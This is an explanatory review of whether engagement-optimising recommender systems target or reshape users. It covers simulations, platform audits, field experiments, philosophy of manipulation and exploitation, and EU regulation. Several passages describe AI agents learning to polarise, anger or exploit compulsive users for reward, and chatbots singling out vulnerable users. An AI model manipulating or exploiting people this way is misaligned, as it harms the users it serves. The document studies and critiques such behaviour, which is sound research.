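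Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, make nearly the opposite assumption. In their model, engagement is the product of the user's opinion and the recommendation's stance. A user whose opinion is twice as strong engages twice as much with the same recommendation, and engagement has no cap.

Their recommender doesn't learn from data. They work out mathematically what the best recommendations would be over an endless horizon, for users who influence one another and whose inner beliefs keep pulling their opinions back. The objective rewards engagement, with weight e. It has a penalty a for polarised opinions, a penalty b for moving opinions away from where they would settle without the recommender, and a penalty c for heavy exposure. They prove that a unique best policy exists, and that opinions remain stable under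 it, if

a + b > e²/(4c)

When the weights differ between users or topics, e is the largest engagement weight and the others are the smallest penalties. Doubling the engagement weight quadruples the combined penalty this condition requires. If the engagement weight is too large, opinions can grow without bound, or there may be no best policy.

These models give different results for shaping largely because they use different assumptions about how likely a user is to click after being shaped. In Sparr's model, the upper limit on clicks is the same whatever the user believes. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, a polarised user clicks more, up to 75% of the time, and in Mariano and Frasca's, engagement can rise indefinitely. We need data on real people, rather than better learning algorithms, to find out which assumption is closest to the truth.

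Some simulations use language models as users, so researchers don't have to write an explicit rule for how tastes change. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a base profile drawn from past behaviour and a second that changes as recommendations accumulate. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) reports ten runs with networks of 100 such users. After 200 steps, average polarisation was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with recommendations than when users interacted only with their neighbours.

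Recommendations also gave users more to read, and the differences shrank once the researchers matched the number of items each user saw. The study compares networks with and without recommendations, so it can't show whether an agent would learn to polarise people for reward. The opinions a language model expresses may also change more or less than a person's would.

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate users who themselves learn. Each user's choices combine habit, which favours whatever has been rewarding before, with planning. The baseline recommender is a bandit that earns 1 when the user accepts a recommendation and loses 1 when the user rejects it. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

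Users usually became addicted if most content was addictive for them. If it wasn't, they gradually left the platform for healthier activities. Few users in either group settled into moderate use. For a bandit, the addiction is only a side effect, because the users formed the habit through their own learning while the bandit kept showing them what they accepted.

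## What studies of deployed recommenders show

Simulated users change in whatever way researchers program them to. To find out whether deployed recommenders target or shape real people, one has to ask three separate questions, each of which needs its own kind of study:

- Does the feed respond to inferred traits? In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run fake accounts that behave like different kinds of people and compare what the platform shows them.
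- Does the feed change users' preferences or opinions? In a randomised experiment, researchers change the feed for some real people, chosen by chance, and then compare them with the others.
- Does the feed change users because the change raises reward? To answer this, someone has to inspect what the operator trains the system to maximise, and over what period.

Audits that use fake accounts can't detect preference shaping, because a fake account has no opinions to change. Researchers can survey real users to measure changes in their opinions, but they can't learn from a survey what the recommender was rewarded for during training.

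### Does the feed respond to inferred traits?

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports 323 week-long audit runs. On the first day, a bot watched up to 400 videos aligned with one party. For the next six days, it watched TikTok's "For You" page while the researchers recorded the recommendations. Other bots skipped the first day, to imitate people with no interest in politics. The researchers gave each bot a location in New York, Texas or Georgia, so any consistent difference between Democratic and Republican bots in the same state is a response to what they had watched. The audit found systematic partisan skews in the recommendations.

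This kind of audit tests the link in the recommendation diagram from the agent's record of a user to the posts it shows, but not how well the record reflects people's actual politics. A bot that watches 400 Republican videos in a day is much easier to classify than a Republican who mostly watches cooking videos.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, gave their bots real people's viewing histories. They chose 125 histories from a US panel, 93 of them dominated by far-right news. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos from it. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

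On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less-partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrist histories and grew with the amount of far-right content in the history. Ten more far-right videos among the first 60 widened the difference by 0.02 to 0.03 points, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08.

YouTube's recommendations still depended on users' politics. In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. When bots watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the homepage took longer to change, but the sidebar adjusted just as quickly. So the feed depends on an estimate of the user's political leaning, which YouTube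 updates based on recent behaviour.

These results apply to YouTube in early 2023, well after it changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content. The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and a slower test might have produced different results.

Differences between people's feeds don't all come from the algorithm, though. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred US users would see in X's algorithmic feed and in its chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. They then worked out how much of the political content was conservative:

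| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Republicans and Independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |

The two groups differed by 47 percentage points without the algorithm and by 45 with it, so on this measure the difference already existed in the accounts people followed. But the algorithm also promoted posts by political activists, and it promoted those on the user's own side more strongly.

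### Does the feed change people?

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, and published the results in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues recount that the switch changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources found no effect on attitudes either.

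Several later experiments didn't need a platform's cooperation. Gauthier and colleagues paid active US users to stay on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Three quarters of the participants had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the study tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension that reorders posts on X as the page loads. A language model picked out posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others.

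Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, applied the same technique to Facebook, X and Reddit at once, with five alternative rankings. For example, one moved up posts that showed compassion or curiosity, and another added news from credible sources.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube with real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from four options. A "slanted" version offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other, while a "balanced" version offered two of each. In a separate experiment, the researchers assigned people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

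Most of these studies measured affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

| Experiment | People | Length of treatment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; no effect on affective polarisation |
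| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No significant effect on either |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues, all five rankings pooled | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Affective polarisation 0.03 standard deviations lower |
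| Liu and colleagues, four experiments | 8,883 | One session of 15 to 30 minutes | No detectable polarising effect |

The effects on X were large enough to matter in politics. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, 25% of those who were switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Of those who were switched, 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed.

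The effects on hostility are small and less certain. Piccardi and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling, so either effect could be close to zero. The two effects are also about the same size, which is odd because the group that warmed saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, while the group that cooled saw only 23% more. The extra posts may have been more provoking, or the estimates may be noisy.

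Stray and colleagues' rankings reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. They estimate that this gap has grown by 0.6 degrees a year in the US over the long run, so the reduction offsets two or three years of growth. But six months of treatment had no larger effect than one week did in Piccardi and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough, because the rankings were different and didn't apply on people's phones. Still, it gives no sign that the effects build up over time, as they would have to for an agent to change people's attitudes greatly in small steps.

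Hostility may have responded to some changes and not others because of what the changes targeted. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España suggests that interventions which only adjust people's exposure to political views often do little, while those that target animosity have a measurable effect. This fits the Meta results and those of Piccardi and colleagues. It fits Stray and colleagues' results less well, because two rankings individually reduced polarisation by a significant amount, and one of them only added news.

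Most of these outcomes are opinions. Preferences are harder to measure with a survey, but Gauthier and colleagues have some behavioural evidence. Among users whose accounts they could check, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the users who were switched had gone back to the chronological feed, they would still have seen about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those who had stayed on it.

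People may have followed new accounts because their tastes changed, or because the algorithm showed them accounts they would have liked all along. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The shift in political views makes it more plausible that people themselves changed, but someone's views on Ukraine could change without any change in what they enjoy reading.

### How an experiment can miss an effect

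Participants in Liu and colleagues' study watched for only 23 minutes on average before answering the survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't rule out effects from longer exposure, or effects on a small group of vulnerable people. Two weeks can be enough for some outcomes. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* describes an experiment with 3,395 people in France and Germany, in which the treatment group followed two news accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks. However, those accounts were not chosen to maximise engagement.

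Users' own choices can also cancel out a change in the feed. A user of Liu and colleagues' platform might watch one assigned video and then four recommended ones. If they pick at random, on average about 2.5 of the four will be from the first video's side in the slanted version and 2 in the balanced version. If they always pick their own side, all four will be from that side in either version, because both always offer at least one such video. However, Liu and colleagues found that the slanted version did change what people watched, and that the assigned first video, which nobody chose, had some effect on the attitudes of ideological moderates.

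On real platforms, people have even more ways to undo a change, such as skipping posts, searching for what they want or opening another app. In the X experiment, about 15% of participants said they hadn't kept to their assigned feed most of the time.

When an experiment switches an algorithm off, its users have also already adapted to the algorithm, which can hide its effects. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect from switching it off, even though that part of their study had three times as many people as the part that switched it on, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference. Their explanation is that people who have used the algorithm for years already follow the accounts it promoted, and keep seeing their posts in the chronological feed. If this is right, the Meta experiments could have found no effect even if the algorithm had changed people's politics years before.

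Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from everyone else in ways that make them react more strongly to the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they can't rule out differences in personality. An experiment on people who had never used the platform would help settle this.

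Adaptation also makes the YouTube audit harder to interpret. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define a person's "preference" as the difference between what the person watched and what the bots watched. If years of recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, they would count that taste as the person's own. The audit is good evidence that YouTube wasn't leading people to more partisan videos than they would have picked at the time, but it can't show where their tastes came from.

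Some effects may be too small for academics to detect. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier draft of the YouTube study, acknowledged this limit. Stray and colleagues' effect, to two figures, was 0.027 standard deviations. Researchers who surveyed two equal groups once would need about 21,500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. (Stray and colleagues managed with fewer because they compared people's answers with their own earlier answers.)

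Finally, these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people and leave everyone else's unchanged. If a whole platform stopped promoting angry posts, people would presumably write fewer of them, and the experiments can't capture that. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models the debate as a whole. In the model, a chronological feed consistently makes the debate less segregated, even though Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on individuals' polarisation. This is a reason to be careful with the null results, but the finding depends on the model's assumptions.

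### Does the feed change people because the change raises reward?

Outsiders know roughly what some feeds are built to predict. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. According to a 2021 press report, TikTok's system predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

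By this description, both are static predictors, so their training does not reward them for changing users. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X (formerly Twitter) only a few months after April 2023. If the ranking still worked the same way, the conservative shift was probably a side effect.

A list of predictions isn't enough to tell whether a recommender will shape users' preferences, however, because it leaves out how the company chooses between versions of the algorithm. Milli and colleagues note that platforms test ranking algorithms on live users to find which retain people best. Such tests are an outer loop, which can favour shaping even when each version optimises only for immediate reward, as in Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

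Gauthier and colleagues say their results may also depend on the preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk. But they cite an earlier study which found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, long before he bought the company. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had, on average, almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, as one would expect from ranking by engagement. The same survey results could come from an agent that had learned to shape users, a short-sighted agent that shaped them by accident, or an owner with political aims.

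The evidence is mixed on whether making people more hostile would increase a recommender's reward. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Adding or removing hostile posts made no significant difference to likes, reposts or time spent on X. Stray and colleagues' less polarising rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 on X. If hostility greatly increased engagement, removing it should have reduced active time by more than this.

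However, these figures combine the effect of more clickable posts with the effect of changes in users, and an incentive to shape people depends only on the second. To separate the two, researchers could give two random groups different feeds for several months and then show both groups the same posts. If one group clicked more on those posts, its earlier feed must have changed people in a way that raises reward. None of the experiments in the table reports a later phase in which both groups saw the same posts.

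Gauthier and colleagues' results weakly suggest such an effect. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers switched the algorithm on for one group of users, but fell by only 0.06 when they switched it off for another. One would expect this difference if the algorithm had changed people, or the accounts they follow, so that any feed now holds their attention better. But the estimates' confidence intervals overlap, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

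A feed can also raise engagement at its users' expense without changing them. Milli and colleagues tested this in February 2023 with 806 Twitter users, who rated the first ten tweets from the platform's algorithm and the ten newest from accounts they followed. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they made readers feel worse about that side (0.17). Overall, participants wanted to see tweets like the algorithm's slightly more (0.06), but they wanted to see political tweets like those it picked less (0.18). Twitter had found in internal tests that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform.

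A system could produce this pattern without shaping users' preferences, simply by learning which tweets people react to and showing them those, whether or not they want to see them. Milli and colleagues measured people's immediate feelings about single tweets, which may have faded within minutes. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they were reading, but the emotions they reported after the week was over did not differ significantly.

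Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the same twenty or so tweets by what each person said they wanted to see. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It was about as hostile towards that side as the algorithm's selection.

An operator could find out much more than any of these researchers. It knows what it trains its system on and how it chooses between versions, and it could run the two-phase test on far more users. With 20 million users in each group, a single comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in later clicks of about 0.0009 standard deviations, a thirtieth of the effect that Stray and colleagues found on polarisation. Training on data from that many users could in principle respond to equally small effects, so a recommender could gain from influencing its users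 in ways far too weak for any of the experiments above to detect.

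## When targeting is exploitation and shaping is manipulation

Evidence that a recommender targets or shapes its users doesn't by itself show that it wrongs them. A good bookseller works out what her customers are like, and a good teacher changes what his pupils enjoy, but few people would call the bookseller an exploiter or the teacher a manipulator. Whether a recommender wrongs its users also depends on what exploitation and manipulation are, and philosophers disagree about both.

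### Four tests for manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, don't settle on a single definition of manipulation by an AI system. They describe four features that a definition might require, and the strictest definition would require all of them:

- Incentive: the system earns more reward in training if it changes people's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or psychological states.
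- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the person would have been better off, on balance, if the system had not acted as it did.

Read literally, the incentive test covers almost every recommender, because a click is behaviour and any agent rewarded for clicks has an incentive to cause them. Carroll and colleagues don't consider an incentive sufficient for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. They don't consider it necessary either, because an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance. But they expect incentives in training to explain much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

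A system has intent in this sense, whether or not it is conscious, if it reliably acts on an incentive rather than stumbling into manipulative behaviour, for instance while exploring. One possible test, based on work by Kenton and colleagues, is to change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether its policy adapts. Ashton, one of the paper's four authors, has proposed a stricter standard drawn from criminal law. The system must have had alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action will cause it, and benefit from it.

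Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated political feed would probably pass the adaptation check, because its polarising phase increases reward only if articles change users. It is less clear whether the system foresees anything, because its table of estimates predicts future reward, not anyone's opinions.

Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion in being covert. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully agree to it, and coercion if they know about it but don't agree. But users can know that an algorithm picks their videos without knowing how the operator trained it, and Carroll and colleagues find no general answer to how much ignorance makes an influence covert. The harm test is also difficult to apply, because it is hard to say whether someone is better off when their preferences have changed.

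### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Someone who persuades you openly offers reasons or incentives. Someone who coerces you removes every acceptable option but one, and you know it is happening. Someone who manipulates you interferes with how you make decisions without your knowledge.

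They illustrate this with two groups of friends. You love martinis but shouldn't drink. The first group keeps putting fine martinis in front of you until you give in. You have made a worse decision, but you knew what they were doing, so they haven't manipulated you. The second group knows you worry about your weight, and posts articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You decide not to drink. These friends have manipulated you, even though you agree the decision was a good one. On this view, manipulation is wrong because it takes away people's authorship of their own decisions, and it need not leave anyone worse off overall.

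An influence can count as open even if people don't understand exactly how it works. Most smokers, for example, can guess roughly why there is a gruesome picture on the packet. But if they learned that the alcohol industry had paid officials to put it there, they would rightly feel manipulated, because a normally reliable assumption about its purpose was false.

The same standard is useful for feeds. Most people probably assume that a feed shows them things they are likely to click or watch. Targeting usually fits that assumption, but the polarising phase of the simulated political feed does not. A user who knew in general terms how feeds work would still be wrong about why articles from the opposing side kept appearing.

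Other philosophers think manipulation can happen in the open. In one of their examples, an employee who wants a promotion openly tries to make a rival colleague, a recovering alcoholic, relapse. Susser and colleagues reply that if the colleague can't resist, he has been coerced, and if he can but drinks anyway, he has acted on a bad reason. This reply seems least convincing for addiction, where people often keep some control but not enough. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a middle position, that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but relying on it sometimes backfires. Hidden influence is still a common working definition, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses it to test an interface that exposes manipulation by chatbots.

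### Taking unfair advantage

To exploit someone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), is to take unfair advantage of them, using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. The word "unfair" matters, since a chess player who exploits a gap in the opponent's defence does nothing wrong. (Some philosophers leave it out. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, defines exploitation as making use of someone by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and treats its wrongness as a further question.)

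An exploiter has to gain something, which distinguishes exploitation from mere abuse. The operator of a recommender gains money from clicks. The agent's reward is only a number used in training, so it makes more sense to say that the operator exploits people through the agent.

A person can gain from a exchange that exploits them. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out that someone who sells a bottle of water for $1,000 to a hiker lost in the desert leaves the hiker better off than if they had never met. The hiker is still worse off than she would have been after a fair sale. Similarly, the widow who watches videos about grief might be better off with the feed than without it. The platform may still be exploiting her if it shows her extra adverts because it has learned that she won't leave.

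Wertheimer considers a price fair if the good would fetch it in a competitive market where neither side takes special unfair advantage of the other's decision-making or circumstances. John Locke similarly thought, in the 17th century, that a merchant could charge more for corn in a town near famine, where everyone pays the higher price. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a distressed ship £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. Targeting makes the captain's situation much more common, because the operator can adjust its offer to each person's need.

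The comparison doesn't apply directly to a free feed, which has no price, so one has to ask instead how much time or money a user would spend if the vulnerability weren't affecting the choice. Pressure also isn't always unfair. Someone who forgot to bring lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and the shop has done nothing wrong by selling it. How severe the pressure is and where it came from both matter.

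### Why the two pairs don't line up

An agent can gain extra reward by targeting users' inferred traits or by shaping their preferences. Either strategy can wrong users by exploiting or manipulating them.

Targeting can be manipulation even when it does not change what people like. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about working out when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure", and said that advertisers could use this information. Facebook replied that the features were not for targeting adverts. Susser and colleagues have no doubt that such a practice is manipulative, and say the only question is whether Facebook engaged in it. In a companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they include targeting in the definition of online manipulation. In their longer article, the only strictly necessary condition is that the influence is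 hidden, and closer targeting makes the manipulation more worrying.

Shaping can also be exploitation. Suppose a company designs a game to get players hooked, tells them so, and then sells them extra turns. The company hides nothing, but it profits from a weakness it created.

### Four cases

The table below assumes an agent that maximises engagement over a long horizon, on a platform whose operator earns more when engagement rises.

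| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm | Unfair advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A feed shows betting to someone it infers is a gambler | Yes | Yes | Partial | Likely | Yes, if he gambles compulsively |
| A music service widens a listener's taste | Yes | Yes | Little | None apparent | No |
| A feed angers users to make them predictable | Yes, if predictable users click more | Yes | Yes | Likely | Probably |
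| A language app builds a habit the user asked for | Yes | Yes | None | None apparent | No |

Suppose the platform told the gambler that it was showing him betting content because he clicks on it late at night and seldom stops. Under the hidden-influence definition, this would end the manipulation, but the platform would still be exploiting him because it would be making money from his compulsion and he could still lose his rent. The agent also only infers that he is a gambler. Someone who bets £5 on a football match once a month may see the same content and not be wronged, so a single policy can exploit some of the people it targets and only entertain others.

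The music service plays a rock fan some jazz each week until she comes to like it, because subscribers with broad tastes cancel less often. It has the same kind of incentive and intent as the feed that angers people. Some researchers would class all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that this would also condemn software that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn. Listeners expect a music service to suggest new things, so this influence is hardly hidden. It would be hidden if the service promoted jazz to save on royalties, because the fan would be wrong about why she was hearing it, even if she enjoyed it just as much.

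The verdict on the angry feed depends on how the agent learned. An agent that gives up clicks now to make people angrier later passes all four tests, if the anger harms them. A static predictor may show the same posts only because they get clicks today, and the lasting anger is then an unplanned side effect. This feed could still manipulate people one post at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists several tactics, including inducing an emotion that makes an action seem more appropriate than it really is. An enraging post can make replying seem more appropriate than it is within seconds, even if the user's long-term preferences stay the same.

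The language app has the clearest defence, which is consent. Carroll and colleagues accept that a person can meaningfully ask a system to influence them, for instance to learn more mathematics. But consent covers only what the person asked for. A user who wanted to practise Spanish every day didn't ask to feel compelled to open the app to keep a streak. If the agent's reward is daily opens, training will favour that compulsion whenever it is easier to produce than Spanish practice.

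### From maximising reward to manipulating people

The general worry about these agents is that they will manipulate users. The argument is that reward comes from users' responses, users can be influenced, some of this influence raises reward, and agents learn to exert it in training, so the result is manipulation. Each step is open to objection.

#### Reward comes from users' responses

Operators don't reward clicks alone. Many platforms add satisfaction surveys to the reward, and they rank some kinds of content lower by hand.

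An agent can influence survey answers as well as clicks. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies have had to explicitly rank clickbait and angry content lower, which suggests that the original reward favoured it. Such adjustments address only the problems the operator already knows about, but they do weaken the argument, because a large enough penalty can stop a harmful strategy from maximising reward.

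#### Users can be influenced

Most field experiments have found little or no effect on political attitudes, and Carroll and colleagues accept that a system that can't easily change people will often have no incentive to do so.

But the premise requires much less than a change in someone's politics. A feed that keeps people up an hour later has influenced them. Targeting requires even less change, since an agent can target a gambler's compulsion that existed before it showed him anything.

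#### Some of this influence raises reward

Perhaps the influence that earns a recommendation agent the most reward is harmless. People who feel worse after using an app may leave it, and in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones.

The threat of people leaving protects users less than it might seem. Suppose angering users gets 5% more clicks from each one who stays. The feed still gets more clicks in total unless more than about 4.8% of them leave. People also leave only over harms that they notice and blame on the app, and a compulsive user may notice the harm and stay anyway. A system can also gain by harming only a small share of users, as the chatbots that singled out 2% of their users did. The objection that users would leave does count against the more specific claim that recommenders gain by making people extreme, which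 the evidence supports only weakly.

#### Training finds it

An agent may have too little data or too short a horizon to learn a strategy that would increase its reward. For strategies that lastingly change users' preferences, the hardest premise to establish is that the agent learns them. No published study has shown that a deployed recommender learned to shape its users' preferences because doing so raised reward.

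The premise is much more likely to hold for targeting, because recommenders ordinarily learn who responds to what. The conditions for shaping also seem to be becoming more common. Carroll and colleagues observe that platforms have been considering reinforcement learning on long-term measures, partly to reduce clickbait, and that this would allow slower forms of manipulation to develop. Live tests that pick the most profitable version of a system can also allow this.

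#### The result is manipulation

Many philosophers would reject this last step because they think manipulation requires someone who intends it. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes the most influential definition of this kind, Robert Noggle's, on which a manipulator intentionally influences another person's attitudes. Susser and colleagues agree that the influence must be hidden intentionally. They argue that we expect hidden causes to affect our decisions all the time, but we don't expect someone to be meddling with them. A recommendation agent has no thoughts about anyone, so if it leads people astray, its influence may be more like that of gloomy weather than that of a con artist.

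One reply is to use the functional kind of intent. Unlike the weather, a trained agent's policy adjusts when its effects on people change. If a human editor used the same strategy as the simulated political feed, most people would call it manipulation.

The other reply concerns the people who run the system. Carroll and colleagues cite Marcia Baron's view that manipulators needn't be aware of any intent to manipulate, and that it is enough to aim at a result and be reckless about how they get it. An operator fits this description well if it asks its agent for more watch time and carries on after receiving evidence that the agent gets it by exploiting compulsion.

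Neither reply covers every recommender. The objection still holds for a static predictor whose operator doesn't know, and couldn't reasonably have known, that the feed was changing people, though the users suffer the same harm. The objection is weaker against the charge of exploitation, because philosophers disagree about whether one can exploit somebody by mistake.

### When the designer wants the effect

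In other cases, a person has the intention and the system is only a tool. Susser and colleagues discuss Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that claimed to have built models of voters in order to "target their inner demons". They also discuss Uber, whose app told drivers who tried to log off that they were, for example, $10 short of earning $330. The figure was arbitrary, but people like to reach goals. Psychologists had already documented this weakness, so no learning algorithm had to discover it.

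A designer can also intend the effect but leave the method to the agent, for example by rewarding only clicks on extreme articles, as Sparr did in one simulation. The agent's own intent then matters less, because the reward already shows what the designer wanted. Internal memos and the definition of the reward are good evidence in such cases. When nobody intended the effect, investigators have to find it in the agent's behaviour, which is much harder without access to the system.

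Carroll and colleagues study manipulation that no designer intended, and insist that designers are still responsible for the safety of their systems.

### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright. Two of its bans correspond roughly to manipulation and exploitation:

| | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the system does | Uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
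| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, and so leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made | Materially distorts it |
| Harm | Causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to |

Both bans apply whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect. Yet the word "purposefully" in the ban on manipulative techniques seems to require intent. While the Act was still a draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposed interpreting this word in terms of incentives, intent and covertness, using a functional sense of intent that an AI system can satisfy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the final ban as applying even where nobody intended to manipulate. On this reading, a company can't defend itself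 by arguing that its agent has no intentions.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't require the technique to be hidden. This fits the gambler, whom a platform can exploit even after telling him what it is doing. But compulsive gambling isn't on the list of vulnerabilities, so Article 5(1)(b) would protect him only if his condition counted as a disability or if the system exploited his poverty. Grief and gullibility aren't on the list either, so anyone challenging a system that exploited those traits would probably have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

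The requirement of significant harm excludes much more. Recommending music that widens a listener's taste is clearly allowed. A feed that made millions of people slightly angrier would be hard to prohibit under either ban, even if the total effect on public life were large.

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidance that month, followed by *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) in July. The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidelines aren't binding and call for case-by-case assessment, and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the bans mean.

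### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with recommenders more directly, requiring platforms to explain their recommenders' main parameters in their terms and conditions. Very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must also offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to assess what someone is like. The DSA also bans adverts that rely on profiling minors or on sensitive data such as health or political opinions.

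These rules mostly concern targeting. A feed that doesn't profile its users can't target them by inferred traits, though it could still change their tastes by showing everyone the same things. The rules are also stricter for adverts than for other recommendations. A platform that profiled someone as an addict and showed him a betting advert on that basis would probably break the rule on health data, but that rule doesn't cover an ordinary video about betting in his feed.

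The DSA also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that a feed significantly harmed a particular user. Its recent cases on addictive design rely on this requirement and not on the AI Act.

In February 2026 the Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok. It objected to the infinite scroll, which keeps "rewarding" people with new videos and can put them into what it called "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and that the fine could reach 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion in revenue it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

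Similar findings against Facebook and Instagram followed in July. In early September, a Commission spokesperson said that Meta and TikTok could still offer commitments, but that neither had offered anything good enough to close the cases (Eunews, 2026).

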